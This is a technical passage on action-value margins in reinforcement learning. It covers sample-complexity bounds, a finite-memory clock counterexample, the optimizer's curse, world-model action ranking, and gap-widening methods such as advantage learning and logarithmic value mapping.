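A model can save data by ruling out actions before any testing. In the earlier example, the owner has ten options: running the machine is worth 9, repairing it 8, and the other eight 3 each. Suppose every value in her model is within 1 of the truth. Then, as in the test on the model margin, an action can't be the best if its value in the model is more than 2 below the highest. The eight poor options are at least 4 below, so she has to test only running and repairing. If each option needs the same number of samples, this saves 80% of the data.

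Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, extend this to Markov decision processes with rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that the learner knows an upper bound β on both the model's reward error and the sum of the absolute errors in its next-state probabilities, which is twice the transition error defined earlier. The model's action-values are then within β/(1−γ)² of the true ones. The learner can drop any action whose value in the model is more than 2β/(1−γ)² below the best, and sample only the rest.

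Without a model, learning a policy that loses at most ε in any state takes about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples of each action in each state, ignoring constants and logarithms. If ε is below the smallest margin, the policy is optimal in every state. For a margin of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, learning an optimal policy takes on the order of 4,000 samples of each action in each state. Estimating every transition to within the earlier worst-case limit of 0.0028 would take about 240,000, even if each action had only two possible outcomes.

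How much an approximate model reduces the total depends on the horizon. Suppose there are 100 states with 20 actions each, and β is 0.005. At γ = 0.9, the learner can drop every action whose value trails the best by more than 1. If this leaves three actions per state, it has to sample 300 state-action pairs instead of 2,000. At γ = 0.99, the threshold rises to 100, which is the largest value any action can have, so the learner can't use the same model to drop any actions.

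The learner needs no new data if only one action remains in every state, but it needs the same order of magnitude of data as it would without the model if the model gives every action the same value. Feng and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no method can use much less data than theirs when the model has a clear gap between the near-best actions and the others.

The method needs a valid β for every state and action. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model that is wrong about only one action in one state can be useless if there is no limit on the size of that error.

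### Why a wide margin does not guarantee easy learning

Sampling every action in every state is impossible when there are too many states. A common remedy is to describe each state and action by a list of d numbers, called features, and to assume that the optimal action-value is a weighted sum of them:

Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

The learner knows the features φ but not the d weights θ, so one might expect the amount of data needed to depend on d and hardly at all on the number of states.

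Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of features d or the number of steps H, even when the optimal action values are linear in the features and the simulator can be started in any state. In their construction, the number of actions is exponential in d, and one secret action is the best in every state. Taking it brings a reward at once. Any other action brings nothing until the last step, where the agent may get a reward with an exponentially small probability. The margin is at least 1/4 in the first state but exponentially small at the last step, so the inverse-square rule suggests that sampling there would take far too many queries.

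Even with wide margins, a learner may need exponentially many attempts to find a good policy if it has no simulator and must start each attempt from the beginning. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) show this in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, using an example with a margin of at least 1/24 in every state.

Again there is a secret best action, and with 4,000 features the construction allows about a million actions. After any action except the best one, the game continues with a probability of at most one half, and neither the reward nor the next state reveals anything about which action is best. The learner can find the best action only by happening to choose it or by reaching the last step, where the rewards depend on it. The chance of the game continuing through 30 such moves is less than one in a billion.

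The half-margin rule still holds here, and a value error below 1/48 would be enough to choose correctly everywhere. Estimates that accurate are hard to get, though. When the owner tests a machine, each result is a sample of the value she wants to know, but in a sequence, a learner can't sample an action-value directly until it knows the best later actions.

A simulator removes this difficulty if the margins are wide. The learner can begin at the last step, where the immediate reward is all that matters, and estimate the weights there. Once the value error is below half the margin, it knows the best action in every last-step state. It can then move back one step and follow these actions to get proper samples, and so on to the start. No mistakes pass from one step to the next, and the total amount of data is polynomial in d, H and the inverse of the margin. Wang, Wang and Kakade summarize the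 four cases:

| | With a simulator | Without a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum margin | exponential | exponential |
| Constant minimum margin | polynomial | exponential |

Both constructions use an enormous number of actions, but the problem can be hard with far fewer. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves an exponential lower bound for planning with a simulator and no minimum margin when the number of actions is only about the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, that is 10 actions, ignoring constants. Weisz et al. expect a similar result for learning without a simulator when the margin is constant. If the number of actions is fixed, their planner TensorPlan needs only polynomially many queries in several of these settings, but the exponent grows with the number of actions.

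Several extra assumptions make learning efficient again without a simulator:

- **Deterministic transitions.** If the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, a constant margin is enough for polynomial learning. If the rewards are deterministic too, no margin is needed.
- **Losses that aren't concentrated in rare states.** Wang, Wang and Kakade require the average squared loss of every policy to be at most a constant times the square of its average loss. A policy that loses 1 in one state out of a million and nothing elsewhere has a ratio of a million, so this condition excludes it unless the constant is that large.
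- **Features without rare extremes.** Their alternative condition, hypercontractivity, requires that no weighted sum of the features is almost always near zero but occasionally very large. Normally distributed features satisfy it.
- **More linearity.** The hard examples assume only that the optimal action-values are linear. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) assumes this for the action-values of every policy, together with deterministic transitions. The number of attempts that lose more than ε is then at most about d²H⁴/ε². Another option is to assume that the rewards and transition probabilities themselves are linear in the features, as Zhang and colleagues do for their gap-dependent bounds.

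The conditions on losses and features make average errors informative, but they still require a minimum margin. In the hard example, the informative states at the last step are exponentially rare, so the average error can be low even if the errors in those states are large. The conditions prevent losses and features from being concentrated in this way, so a low average error implies that the value error is below half the margin in nearly all the states that matter. Wang, Wang and Kakade prove that their algorithm then needs a polynomial number of attempts, however many actions there are. But both conditions must hold for every policy, including those the learner has never tried, so they are hard to verify from data.

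## Do imperfect world models preserve the margin?

An imperfect world model can fail to preserve the margin by giving two actions nearly the same value when one is clearly better in reality, or by ranking a worse action first. Lumbreras and colleagues construct a world in which every classical model with a finite memory makes one of these errors along the same sequence of events. That sequence is so improbable that the result matters more in theory than in practice. A more common problem is that choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours actions that the model overvalues.

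Lumbreras and colleagues call the first failure loss of decision resolution. As the sequence of events continues, the true margin keeps returning to at least some fixed size, while the model margin at those moments gets arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose running the machine is worth 9 and repairing it 8, but the model values them at 8.51 and 8.50. The model still ranks the actions correctly, so an owner who can read its values exactly makes the right choice, but one who has to estimate them from random simulations needs about 10,000 times as many simulations as she would with a margin of 1. For the second failure, Lumbreras and colleagues average the decision loss over all the decisions in the sequence.

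### A clock that never settles into a pattern

The world in their proof is a clock that ticks until it breaks. After each reset, the clock draws a hidden lifetime, which is the number of ticks before the break. Its age is the number of ticks since the reset. At each step, the agent has three options:

- Wait lets the clock run for one more step. A tick adds one to its age, and a break resets it.
- Maintain resets the clock for a fixed cost.
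- Probe is a bet on whether the clock would have ticked again. It resets the clock whatever the result.

The probability of a lifetime of ℓ ticks is

λˡ · sin²(ℓα/2), with l = ℓ ≥ 1,

and the remaining probability goes to a lifetime of zero. The number λ is at most one half, so long lifetimes are rare. The sine makes the chance of another tick rise and fall with age. Each tick advances an angle by α, and because α is not a rational multiple of π, the angle never returns to exactly the same place. The pattern of tick probabilities therefore never repeats.

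In the main version, Maintain costs a small amount η. Probe pays 1 − λ − η after a tick and costs λ + η after a break. If S(t) is the chance of another tick at age t, Probe has an expected reward of S(t) − λ − η. Both actions reset the clock, so what follows is the same and cancels:

Q(Probe) − Q(Maintain) = S(t) − λ.

Wait costs 1 + η whatever happens and is always the worst choice. Probe is therefore best when S(t) is above λ, Maintain is best when it is below, and the true margin is |S(t) − λ| for every discount factor. With λ = 0.4 and α = π/√2, the values that Lumbreras and colleagues use in their simulations, the first ages look like this:

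| Ticks so far | Chance of another tick | Best action | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Maintain | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Maintain | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.93 | Probe | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.23 | Maintain | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.36 | Maintain | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.78 | Probe | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.19 | Maintain | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.54 | Probe | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.62 | Probe | 0.22 |

The best action seems to follow a cycle of three, but the cycle fails at age 8. Any longer cycle fails eventually too.

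### Why a finite memory loses track

A classical model with N memory states keeps a probability for each state. Every tick multiplies these probabilities by the same non-negative matrix and rescales them to add up to 1. By Perron–Frobenius theory, the probabilities settle into a repeating cycle. If the cycle has length p, the model's predictions at ages r, r + p, r + 2p and so on approach a single number. The true chance of a tick at those ages keeps moving through its whole range, because p steps of α never add up to a whole number of turns.

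The model's action-values also converge within each of these groups of ages, which leaves two possibilities:

1. In some group, the two highest action-values approach the same number, so the model margin shrinks to zero. The true margin in that group keeps returning to large values, so the model loses decision resolution.
2. In every group, one action stays ahead. The model then recommends that action at every later age in the group, although Probe and Maintain are each best half of the time. It is wrong at least half of the time in the long run, and its average loss is at least a fixed positive amount, however large the memory.

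Lumbreras and colleagues fitted models with 5, 50 and 500 states to the tick probabilities at ages 0 to 1,000. The larger models followed the clock for longer, but eventually each model's prediction became nearly constant and its share of wrong choices approached one half.

A larger memory can even increase the long-run loss. In another comparison, the model with 100 states had a long-run loss of 0.166 per decision, against 0.082 for the one with 18. The larger model's prediction settled at 0.383, just below the threshold of 0.4, so it always recommended Maintain. The smaller model's prediction settled at 0.408, so it always recommended Probe. Both were wrong half of the time, but wrongly choosing Maintain causes about twice as much loss on average, because the chance of a tick can rise 0.6 above the threshold and fall only 0.24 below it. The models were fitted for accurate predictions, without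 regard to which side of 0.4 those predictions ended up on. A model with 479 states settled at 0.407 and had the same long-run loss as the one with 18. This loss is the lowest possible for any finite classical model whose margin doesn't vanish.

### A vanishing margin can still give the right choice

The theorem doesn't rule out a model that loses decision resolution but always chooses correctly. For this clock, three memory states that pass probability around a loop are enough. They can give the clock a chance of surviving t ticks that is proportional to

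0.4ᵗ · (1 + 0.2 · 0.8ᵗ · cos(tα + β)).

With the right choice of β (about −2.946), the predicted chance of another tick is above 0.4 at exactly the ages when the true chance is. The model therefore ranks Probe and Maintain correctly at every age, but its margin shrinks by about a fifth with each tick:

| Ticks so far | True margin | Model margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
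| 9 | 0.22 | 0.010 |

After 50 ticks, the model margin is at most about two millionths. The model's predicted tick probabilities are off by about 0.25 on average in the long run, yet an agent that compares the values exactly loses nothing. An agent that estimates the values from simulations needs about 1.6 times as many simulations with each tick, so it will eventually run out of time. Lumbreras and colleagues give this growing need for simulations as their reason for treating a vanishing margin as a failure.

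### Why three quantum levels are enough

Lumbreras and colleagues also construct a quantum model that reproduces the clock exactly using a single qutrit as memory. A qutrit is a quantum system with three levels. As with a three-state classical memory, at most three of its states can be reliably told apart, but a qutrit can also be in combinations of its levels, called superpositions.

After the first tick, two of the levels store an angle that advances by α with every further tick. The third level is needed to represent a clock that has just been reset. The quantum rotation can continue forever without shrinking, whereas the oscillation in the three-state classical model above has to shrink relative to the rest of the prediction. The quantum model therefore gives every action its true value after every possible history, so its margin always equals the true margin.

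The clock is classical, and only the model's memory is quantum. The proof assumes a perfect rotation, whereas a real device would have some noise. Lumbreras and colleagues leave the effects of noise and of estimating values from a limited number of runs to future work.

### How far the result reaches

Long runs of ticks are rare. With λ = 0.4, an agent that keeps waiting after a reset sees ten ticks in a row about once in 8,000 attempts and twenty about once in 170 million. The chance of a hundred is about 10⁻⁴⁰.

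More memory also postpones the failure. A model that counts ticks is exact until it runs out of states, so 100 states cover every run shorter than 100 ticks, and a 64-bit counter covers about 18 quintillion ticks. Lumbreras and colleagues also test a model that replaces α with a nearby fraction of a full turn and repeats in a cycle. With 18 states, its angle is off by a tenth of a turn after about 160 ticks, while with 100 states it takes about 5,500 ticks to reach the same error.

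In the main version of the clock, an optimal agent never reaches these ages. Wait is always the worst action, so the agent resets the clock at every step and the age stays at zero. Wrong recommendations at later ages do no harm unless something else makes the agent wait.

In reply to the first point, Lumbreras and colleagues say they deliberately weight every decision in the sequence equally, because a rare history can be critical for safety. A self-driving car may seldom meet a pedestrian in its path, but when it does, its model has to rank braking above accelerating. They add that an adversary could exploit the model's errors.

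They prove that the same kind of failure occurs in the choice of actions under other rewards, which make Wait the best action at some ages and Maintain the best at others. For example, suppose the reward for Wait is 0.1 after a tick and −0.9 after a break, while the reward for Maintain is −0.1. After three ticks, another tick has a probability of 0.93, so Wait is best.

A rare mistake can matter more than a common one if it does enough harm. But nobody will ever see this clock tick a hundred times in a row, whereas millions of cars encounter pedestrians in the road every day. The reply about other rewards is also incomplete. With those rewards, Maintain is still the best action just after a reset, so an optimal agent that starts with a new clock still resets it forever. The theorem proves that no finite classical memory can preserve the margin after every possible history, but it doesn't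 estimate how often a real model will lead to a wrong choice.

### Why the chosen action is usually overvalued

Estimates can be right on average for every action and still be too high for the action chosen. Suppose running the machine is worth 9, and the owner knows this exactly. She also has ten repair plans worth 8 each, and her estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 1.5 too high or 1.5 too low. If even one plan gets a high estimate, she chooses a plan she values at 9.5 and loses 1. If the errors are independent, this happens 99.9% of the time, compared with half the time if she had only one plan.

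The action with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value was overestimated, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed even if the estimation method has no bias. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The same effect inflates model margins, most of all when the true margin is small. If two actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true margin is 0 but the model margin averages 0.56. If the true margin is 1, the model margin averages 1.05.

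Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with less reliable estimates moving further. Suppose plans of this kind are usually worth about 8, with a standard deviation of 1. A rough estimate of 10 with an error of 2 should then fall to 8.4, while a careful estimate of 9 with an error of 0.5 should fall only to 8.8, so the plan with the lower original estimate is the better choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the plans are equally promising beforehand, the correction makes the owner less optimistic but doesn't change the ranking of the plans.

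### When a planner searches for the model's errors

The curse gets worse when a planner compares many plans. Suppose the best plan is worth 10 and the model values it correctly. Every other plan is worth 6, and the model's errors on them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The margin is four standard deviations, so any one rival has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of looking better than the best plan. But among a million rivals with independent errors, about 30 will look better, and the planner will pick the one the model overvalues most.

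Researchers call this model exploitation. The planner can't tell a good plan from one that only looks good because of a model error. Similar plans share many of the same errors, so a million plans don't give a million independent chances of a mistake. But most planners concentrate their search on plans with high estimates, which leads them towards the model's most optimistic errors, as Dann and colleagues warn. A margin that protects a choice between two actions may therefore be too small for a planner that can search freely.

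### Training models to choose well

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two world models for robot control were good at separating promising actions from poor ones but bad at ranking the best few. In the PushT task, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, the rank correlation between predicted and actual costs was 0.90 for one model and 0.80 for the other over all candidate action sequences. Among the four candidates each model ranked highest, the correlation fell to 0.11 and 0.13.

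Some of this fall is unavoidable, because the top four have similar predicted costs and a small error can change their order. But the order still mattered when the top four included both successes and failures. When a success was paired with a failure from the same top four, one model ranked the failure higher 49% of the time, which is about chance, and the other did so 38% of the time.

D-JEPA executes the candidates during training and learns from the results to correct their ranking. Each candidate's initial score is a weighted average of its ranks under the two models, where 0 is the best rank and 1 is the worst. The correction changes each score by less than 0.2, so it can't reverse the order of two candidates whose scores differ by more than 0.4. This is the half-margin rule, applied to the correction instead of the error.

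If both models agree on the order of 63 candidates, neighbouring scores differ by only about 0.016, so the correction could move any of the top 25 into first place. The limit rules out candidates near the bottom, but it doesn't protect the original first choice.

D-JEPA performed well, though the size of its gain depends on the comparison. It succeeded in 87.9% of 256 PushT trials, against 77.0% and 83.6% for the two models it started from. Another existing model reached 85.2%, seven fewer successes than D-JEPA. On physical robots, D-JEPA raised the success rate from 64% to 81% over 100 trials. It succeeded in 22 trials where the original method failed, and the reverse happened in 5. In a separate PushT test, averaging four models' rankings succeeded 99.2% of the time, and the learned correction did no better.

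Lee and colleagues train a model to choose between programs directly, without predicting what happens when they run. This avoids the error that a simulator adds at every stage of the run, although a direct estimate's single error could be larger.

They also prove that no selector that first predicts the run can beat the best possible direct selector with the same information, because the prediction adds no information to what is already in the task and the code. But a trained selector is not the best possible one, and reasoning about a run may help it use the information better, so experiments have to settle which approach works better.

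ForeCritic is a language model trained on 5,000 pairs of programs whose real scores are known. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training and 53–62% for general-purpose language models. On the 501 pairs where neither program had appeared in training, it was right 71.5% of the time. The data leave out near-ties, so these figures don't measure how well it handles the smallest margins.

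They then used it in three agents that write machine-learning programs. The time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. Two agents' average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals, and the third's rose from 0.527 to 0.607. A different fast selector, which was right on only 56% of pairs, lowered the scores of all three. These averages come from one run on each of ten tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

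### Finding the errors that change the outcome

A developer can also score a world model by the choices it leads to. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, has a world model choose among five action sequences whose real returns are already known. Four are similar variations and one is random. The score is the return lost by following the model's choice, divided by the difference between the best return and the random sequence's return. A score of zero means the model picked the best sequence.

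In one example, a robot has to press a button, and the five sequences have returns of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. Picking the second-best sequence loses 348 and gives a score of 0.59. Choosing at random would give 0.58 on average, so a score well below 1 doesn't necessarily show skill.

Reka reports the error in predicted rewards separately, because a model can pick the best sequence by luck or because its errors cancel. The test fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps observing and revising its plan.

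If a model leads to poor results, the next step is to find out which of its errors caused them. Li, Lee and colleagues give an example from the video game Pong in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*. An agent scored 21 points in its world model but only 15 in a version that stood in for reality, where the screen sometimes went black. Only two of the 15 blackouts caused the lower score. One happened at step 536, more than 50 steps before the agent lost a point because of it.

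The method replays the run with the model's version of events at some steps and the real version at others, then compares the scores. Each step gets credit for its average effect over many such combinations. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the method first compares large blocks of steps, drops those with no effect and splits the rest. In Pong runs of 100 to 3,000 steps, it found the responsible blackouts with 28 to 156 simulations. In a simple grid world, it worked on runs of a million steps.

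The two blackouts looked the same as the other 13, so average prediction error would not have distinguished the two from the rest. Average error has the same problem with rare states that have large margins.

The method's guarantee assumes that only a few errors matter and that their effects don't cancel. Li and colleagues themselves inserted the errors into simulators, so these conditions held by design. A trained model may have thousands of small errors that partly cancel, which would make the method slower and less reliable.

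### Margins in a language model's probabilities

A language model can also have a margin between its top two actions, but this is usually a difference in log-probability and not in value. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, use such a margin to decide when an agent should ask for criticism before it acts. If q(a) is the probability the model gives to action a, and a₁ and a₂ are the two most probable actions, the margin is

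m = log q(a₁) − log q(a₂).

If the agent's top two actions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, m is about 0.51. If these probabilities are accurate and one of the two actions is correct, the agent's first choice is wrong with probability 1/(1 + eᵐ), or 37.5%.

The log-probability margin is not measured in units of reward, and it may stay the same when every reward doubles. Converting it to a value margin requires a special assumption, such as that the probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(a)/T) for some constant T. Under that assumption, the log-probability margin is the value margin divided by T. Ordinary language model training does not guarantee that such an assumption holds.

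The two margins can favour different actions. Lee and colleagues give an example in which one program always scores 0.6 and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program is slightly more likely to win, but its expected score is only 0.31. A model trained to predict the winner would correctly rank the second program higher, but an agent whose goal is a high average score should choose the first.

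Park and colleagues ask for criticism when a combined measure of uncertainty is high. The measure includes the margin and the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when many actions are about equally likely. They also retrain the agent on its own successful attempts. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, this raised a small language model's success rate from 24.6% to 78.3% with almost the same number of tokens.

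Asking for criticism at every step used five times as many tokens and succeeded on only 62.0% of tasks, since the critic can also be wrong. Removing the margin from the measure lowered success from 78.3% to 74.6%, a difference of five tasks out of 134, which is weak evidence that the margin itself helps.

The formula for the value of criticism multiplies the chance of a mistake by the average gain from correcting it, but the rule used in practice estimates only the chance of a mistake. The agent may therefore ask for help choosing between two equally good actions, where a mistake does no harm, and may not ask when it is 95% sure but a mistake would be disastrous. To tell these cases apart, it would also need to estimate the value margin.

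## Can the margin be enlarged, and does that help?

A learning algorithm can widen the gap between its estimated action-values. This has improved scores in many video games, though researchers disagree about why. Widening the estimated gap doesn't change the true margin, which depends on the rewards, the available actions and how the world responds to them.

### Rescaling and shaping the rewards

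Like the earlier switch from dollars to cents, multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies both the margin and the errors by 100, so the choice stays the same. Scaling helps only if part of the error has a fixed size, for example when a program rounds every value to the nearest whole number.

Designers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a learner, which is called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the learner receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this never changes the optimal policy. Over a whole run, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except Φ(s) for the starting state. Every action-value in a state therefore falls by the same amount:

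Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

In the sequential version of the machine example, repairing the machine was worth 26 and continuing to run it was worth 25.2. A potential of 20 lowers these values to 6 and 5.2, but the margin is still 0.8.

Shaping can still speed up learning, although it doesn't change the margin. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) proves that shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the learner's initial value estimates, provided the learner chooses actions by the differences between their estimated values. A good potential therefore gives the learner better starting estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit depends on the initial estimates and the original rewards, because these affect how well the extra rewards guide exploration. Adding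 a suitable constant to every potential can improve this guidance without changing which states the designer prefers.

### Why short time steps shrink the margin

Since an action-value assumes optimal behaviour after the first action, a bad action that lasts only a fraction of a second has almost the same value as the best one. Suppose a robot is in a state worth 100 and loses 1 for each second it steers the wrong way. If it makes one decision a second, the margin is 1 and the half-margin rule allows a value error of almost 0.5. If it makes a hundred decisions a second, the margin is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.005, but the state is still worth about 100. A robot that ranks the actions wrongly repeats the mistake a hundred times a second, so it still loses 1 per second.

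*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that the difference between an action's value and the state's value shrinks at least in proportion to the time step. As the time step approaches zero, the values of all actions in a state converge to the same value, so in the limit they no longer show which action is best.

Leemon Baird described this problem informally in the 1990s and proposed learning the difference between the two values divided by the length of the time step. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this rescaled gap doesn't shrink as the steps get shorter. Baird's method helps because the learner estimates the difference directly instead of having to detect a gap of 0.01 between two numbers near 100. Dividing after learning ordinary action-values would not help, because it would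 magnify the errors along with the gap.

Another response is to repeat each action for several steps, which *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) develops. This widens the true margin because each choice has a longer effect, but an agent that can't interrupt the repetition reacts more slowly.

### The consistent Bellman operator

In the cake example from the first section, the ordinary action-value of eating is −ε because it is the value of eating now and abstaining from then on. But if a small error makes eating look better than abstaining, the agent will eat every time and lose more. Bellemare and colleagues therefore change how the algorithm calculates the value of a worse action.

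Many algorithms find action-values by repeating the update

Q(s, a) ← E[r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b)],

whose right-hand side is the Bellman operator. The consistent Bellman operator differs from it only when the action leaves the agent in the same state. It then replaces the maximum with Q(s, a), as if the agent would take the same action again. The value q of eating cake now satisfies

q = −ε + (γ/2)·q, which gives q = −ε/(1 − γ/2).

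Abstaining is still worth 0, so the gap grows from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it grows from 0.1 to 0.18, and the tolerance for errors in these values grows from 0.05 to 0.09.

The change has no effect if an action never leads straight back to the same state. But such returns are common when a program divides a continuous problem into a coarse grid. Bellemare and colleagues tested this case with a simulated bicycle that the agent had to balance and ride to a goal one kilometre away. The agent made a hundred decisions a second, and a successful ride usually took at least 50,000. The agent stored values at ten points along each of six dimensions and interpolated between them. One grid cell covered 36 degrees of the bicycle's direction relative to the goal, while a step typically changed it by less than 0.18 degrees.

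The consistent update took fewer rounds than the ordinary one to produce a policy that kept the bicycle upright and reached the goal. Early policies from the ordinary update circled the goal forever. On a coarser grid with eight points per dimension, only the consistent update produced policies that reached the goal.

### Advantage learning

Advantage learning, which Bellemare and colleagues adapted from Baird, doesn't require the agent to return to the same state. It lowers each action's updated value by a fraction α of the amount by which the action currently trails the leader:

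Q(s, a) ← E[r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b)] − α[V(s) − Q(s, a)],

where V(s) is the highest current estimate in state s. The leader loses nothing. A trailing action loses value in every round until its gap G satisfies G = g + αG, where g is its true gap. The gap therefore settles at g/(1−α).

For the machine with α = 0.9, the value of repairing stays at 26 and the value of running on falls from 25.2 to 18, so the gap grows from 0.8 to 8. The 18 is useful for ranking the actions, but it no longer estimates what running on is worth.

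Bellemare and colleagues prove that a modified update eventually leads to the right choice if, for some α of at least 0 and below 1, it meets two conditions:

- It never gives an action a higher value than the ordinary update would.
- It never lowers the ordinary result by more than α[V(s) − Q(s, a)].

The highest value in each state then converges to the true optimal value, and the value of every worse action stays below it. The truly best action may lose value while another action has the highest estimate, but this can't continue forever. If several actions tie for best, only one is sure to keep its full value. The theorem also requires the program to represent every action-value exactly, so it doesn't cover neural networks that approximate them.

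### Which errors a wider gap can absorb

Suppose there are two actions, the later values are fixed, and D is the best action's current lead. If the comparison in the next round has an error n, advantage learning changes the lead to

g + n + αD.

If the errors are independent from round to round, they partly cancel. With α = 0.9, the gap becomes ten times as wide, but the typical error in the lead grows only by a factor of 1/√(1−α²), or about 2.3. The gap is then 4.4 times as wide relative to the typical error.

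A persistent error grows as much as the gap does. If the owner's model overestimates the value of running on by 1, the estimates are 26.2 for running on and 26 for repairing. Advantage learning widens the margin in favor of running on from 0.2 to 2, and the owner still makes the same mistake.

Errors that arise after the update, such as those from interpolating between grid points, may not grow with the gap. If they don't, widening the gap can keep them from changing which action is chosen. Bellemare and colleagues explain the better bicycle policies this way.

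### The Atari tests

Bellemare and colleagues also tested advantage learning on 60 Atari games. The baseline was DQN, an agent that uses a neural network to estimate action-values from the screen. DQN typically makes 15 decisions a second, so most choices have little effect on their own.

In the first experiment, each agent trained for 100 million frames. On each frame, there was a 25% chance that the previous action would repeat in place of the agent's new one. Advantage learning was significantly better than DQN on 37 games and worse on one. In a separate experiment with 200 million frames and no random repeats, the median gain was 8.4% and the average was 27.0%. A few large improvements raised the average, including a rise in the Asterix score from about 6,100 to 12,900.

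Less overestimation may also have contributed to these gains. In a test episode of Space Invaders, the new agents had wider gaps and lower, more realistic value estimates. The ordinary update tends to overestimate values because of the optimizer's curse, most of all when the actions have similar values. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that widening the gaps reduces this bias. The tests don't show how much of the gain came from less overestimation and how much from more reliable rankings.

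### Are small gaps the problem, or unequal ones?

In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) directly tested the idea that small gaps make learning difficult, and the idea failed. They were studying why agents that approximate action-values often learn badly when the discount factor is low. Their task was a chain of 50 states in which the best action was always to move left. They updated every state and action in turn, so exploration did not affect the results.

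A table with a separate entry for each state and action worked at every discount factor. When neighbouring states shared features, performance dropped sharply if the discount factor was below a certain threshold, even though these features could represent the correct values exactly. The threshold was higher when each feature covered more states.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested two explanations. If the gaps were too small in absolute terms, multiplying all rewards by 100 should have helped. If the gaps were too small relative to the values, adding 100 to every action-value should have made learning worse. Neither change had a significant effect.

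They concluded that the gaps differed too much between states. They measured this with the action-gap deviation κ, the standard deviation of log₁₀ of the gap across all states with a nonzero gap. To see why κ rises when γ falls, suppose every move succeeds and the only reward is 1, at the left end. In the nth state from the left, moving left is worth γⁿ⁻¹. Moving right delays the reward by two steps, so it is worth γⁿ⁺¹, except in the last state, where it ends the task.

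| γ | Gap in the 1st state | Gap in the 49th state | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0012 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0000000000000027 | 4.3 |

At γ = 0.5, the half-margin rule allows an error of almost 0.375 in the first state but only about 10⁻¹⁵ in the 49th. But training that minimizes squared error may push the errors towards a similar size in every state. Van Seijen and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and say it needs further experiments. Multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every gap by 100, so κ doesn't change.

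Advantage learning also leaves κ unchanged, because it eventually multiplies every gap by the same factor, 1/(1−α). It still improved the Atari scores, which suggests that unequal gaps aren't the only problem. The chain experiment didn't test advantage learning, so it doesn't refute the case for it, but it shows that making every gap larger isn't enough by itself.

### Learning logarithms of values

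To make the gaps more equal, van Seijen and colleagues train the agent on a transformed value,

f(x) = c·ln(x + γᵏ) + d,

where c, d and k are constants. In the simplified chain, the logarithms of γⁿ⁻¹ and γⁿ⁺¹ differ by −2·ln γ whatever n is. The gap is therefore about 0.21 in nearly every state when γ is 0.9, and about 1.39 when γ is 0.5. The term γᵏ keeps the logarithm finite when a value is zero. It also sets a limit of about k steps on how far away a reward of 1 can be before the agent can no longer represent its value accurately.

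Taking logarithms can reverse a choice between uncertain rewards. If one action always gives 0.5 and another gives 1 or 0.1 with equal probability, the second has the higher average, 0.55, but averaging its logarithms and converting back gives only 0.32. The method therefore first averages over random outcomes on the ordinary scale, using small steps, and then updates the logarithm. It also learns positive and negative rewards separately, because negative numbers have no logarithm. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the resulting values converge to the true ones under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning.

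On the full chain, the method learned well at every discount factor, which supports their explanation. However, the gaps became nearly equal only in the part that learned positive rewards. The researchers suggest that negative rewards matter less here because avoiding them usually requires planning only a few steps ahead.

Van Seijen and colleagues also built a version of DQN with this method and tested it on 55 Atari games. It performed strongly at a discount factor of γ = 0.96, whereas ordinary DQN did best at 0.99 in tests on six of the games. Much lower values brought no further improvement, and they suspect other effects contributed to the result. The evidence for their explanation is therefore much stronger on the chain than on Atari.

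### When the wrong action is in the lead

Advantage learning can take longer to correct a mistake. Suppose the owner's estimates rate running on 8 higher than repairing, and new information then shows that repairing is better by 0.8. With later values fixed, the ordinary update corrects the order in one round, while advantage learning with α = 0.9 takes seven.

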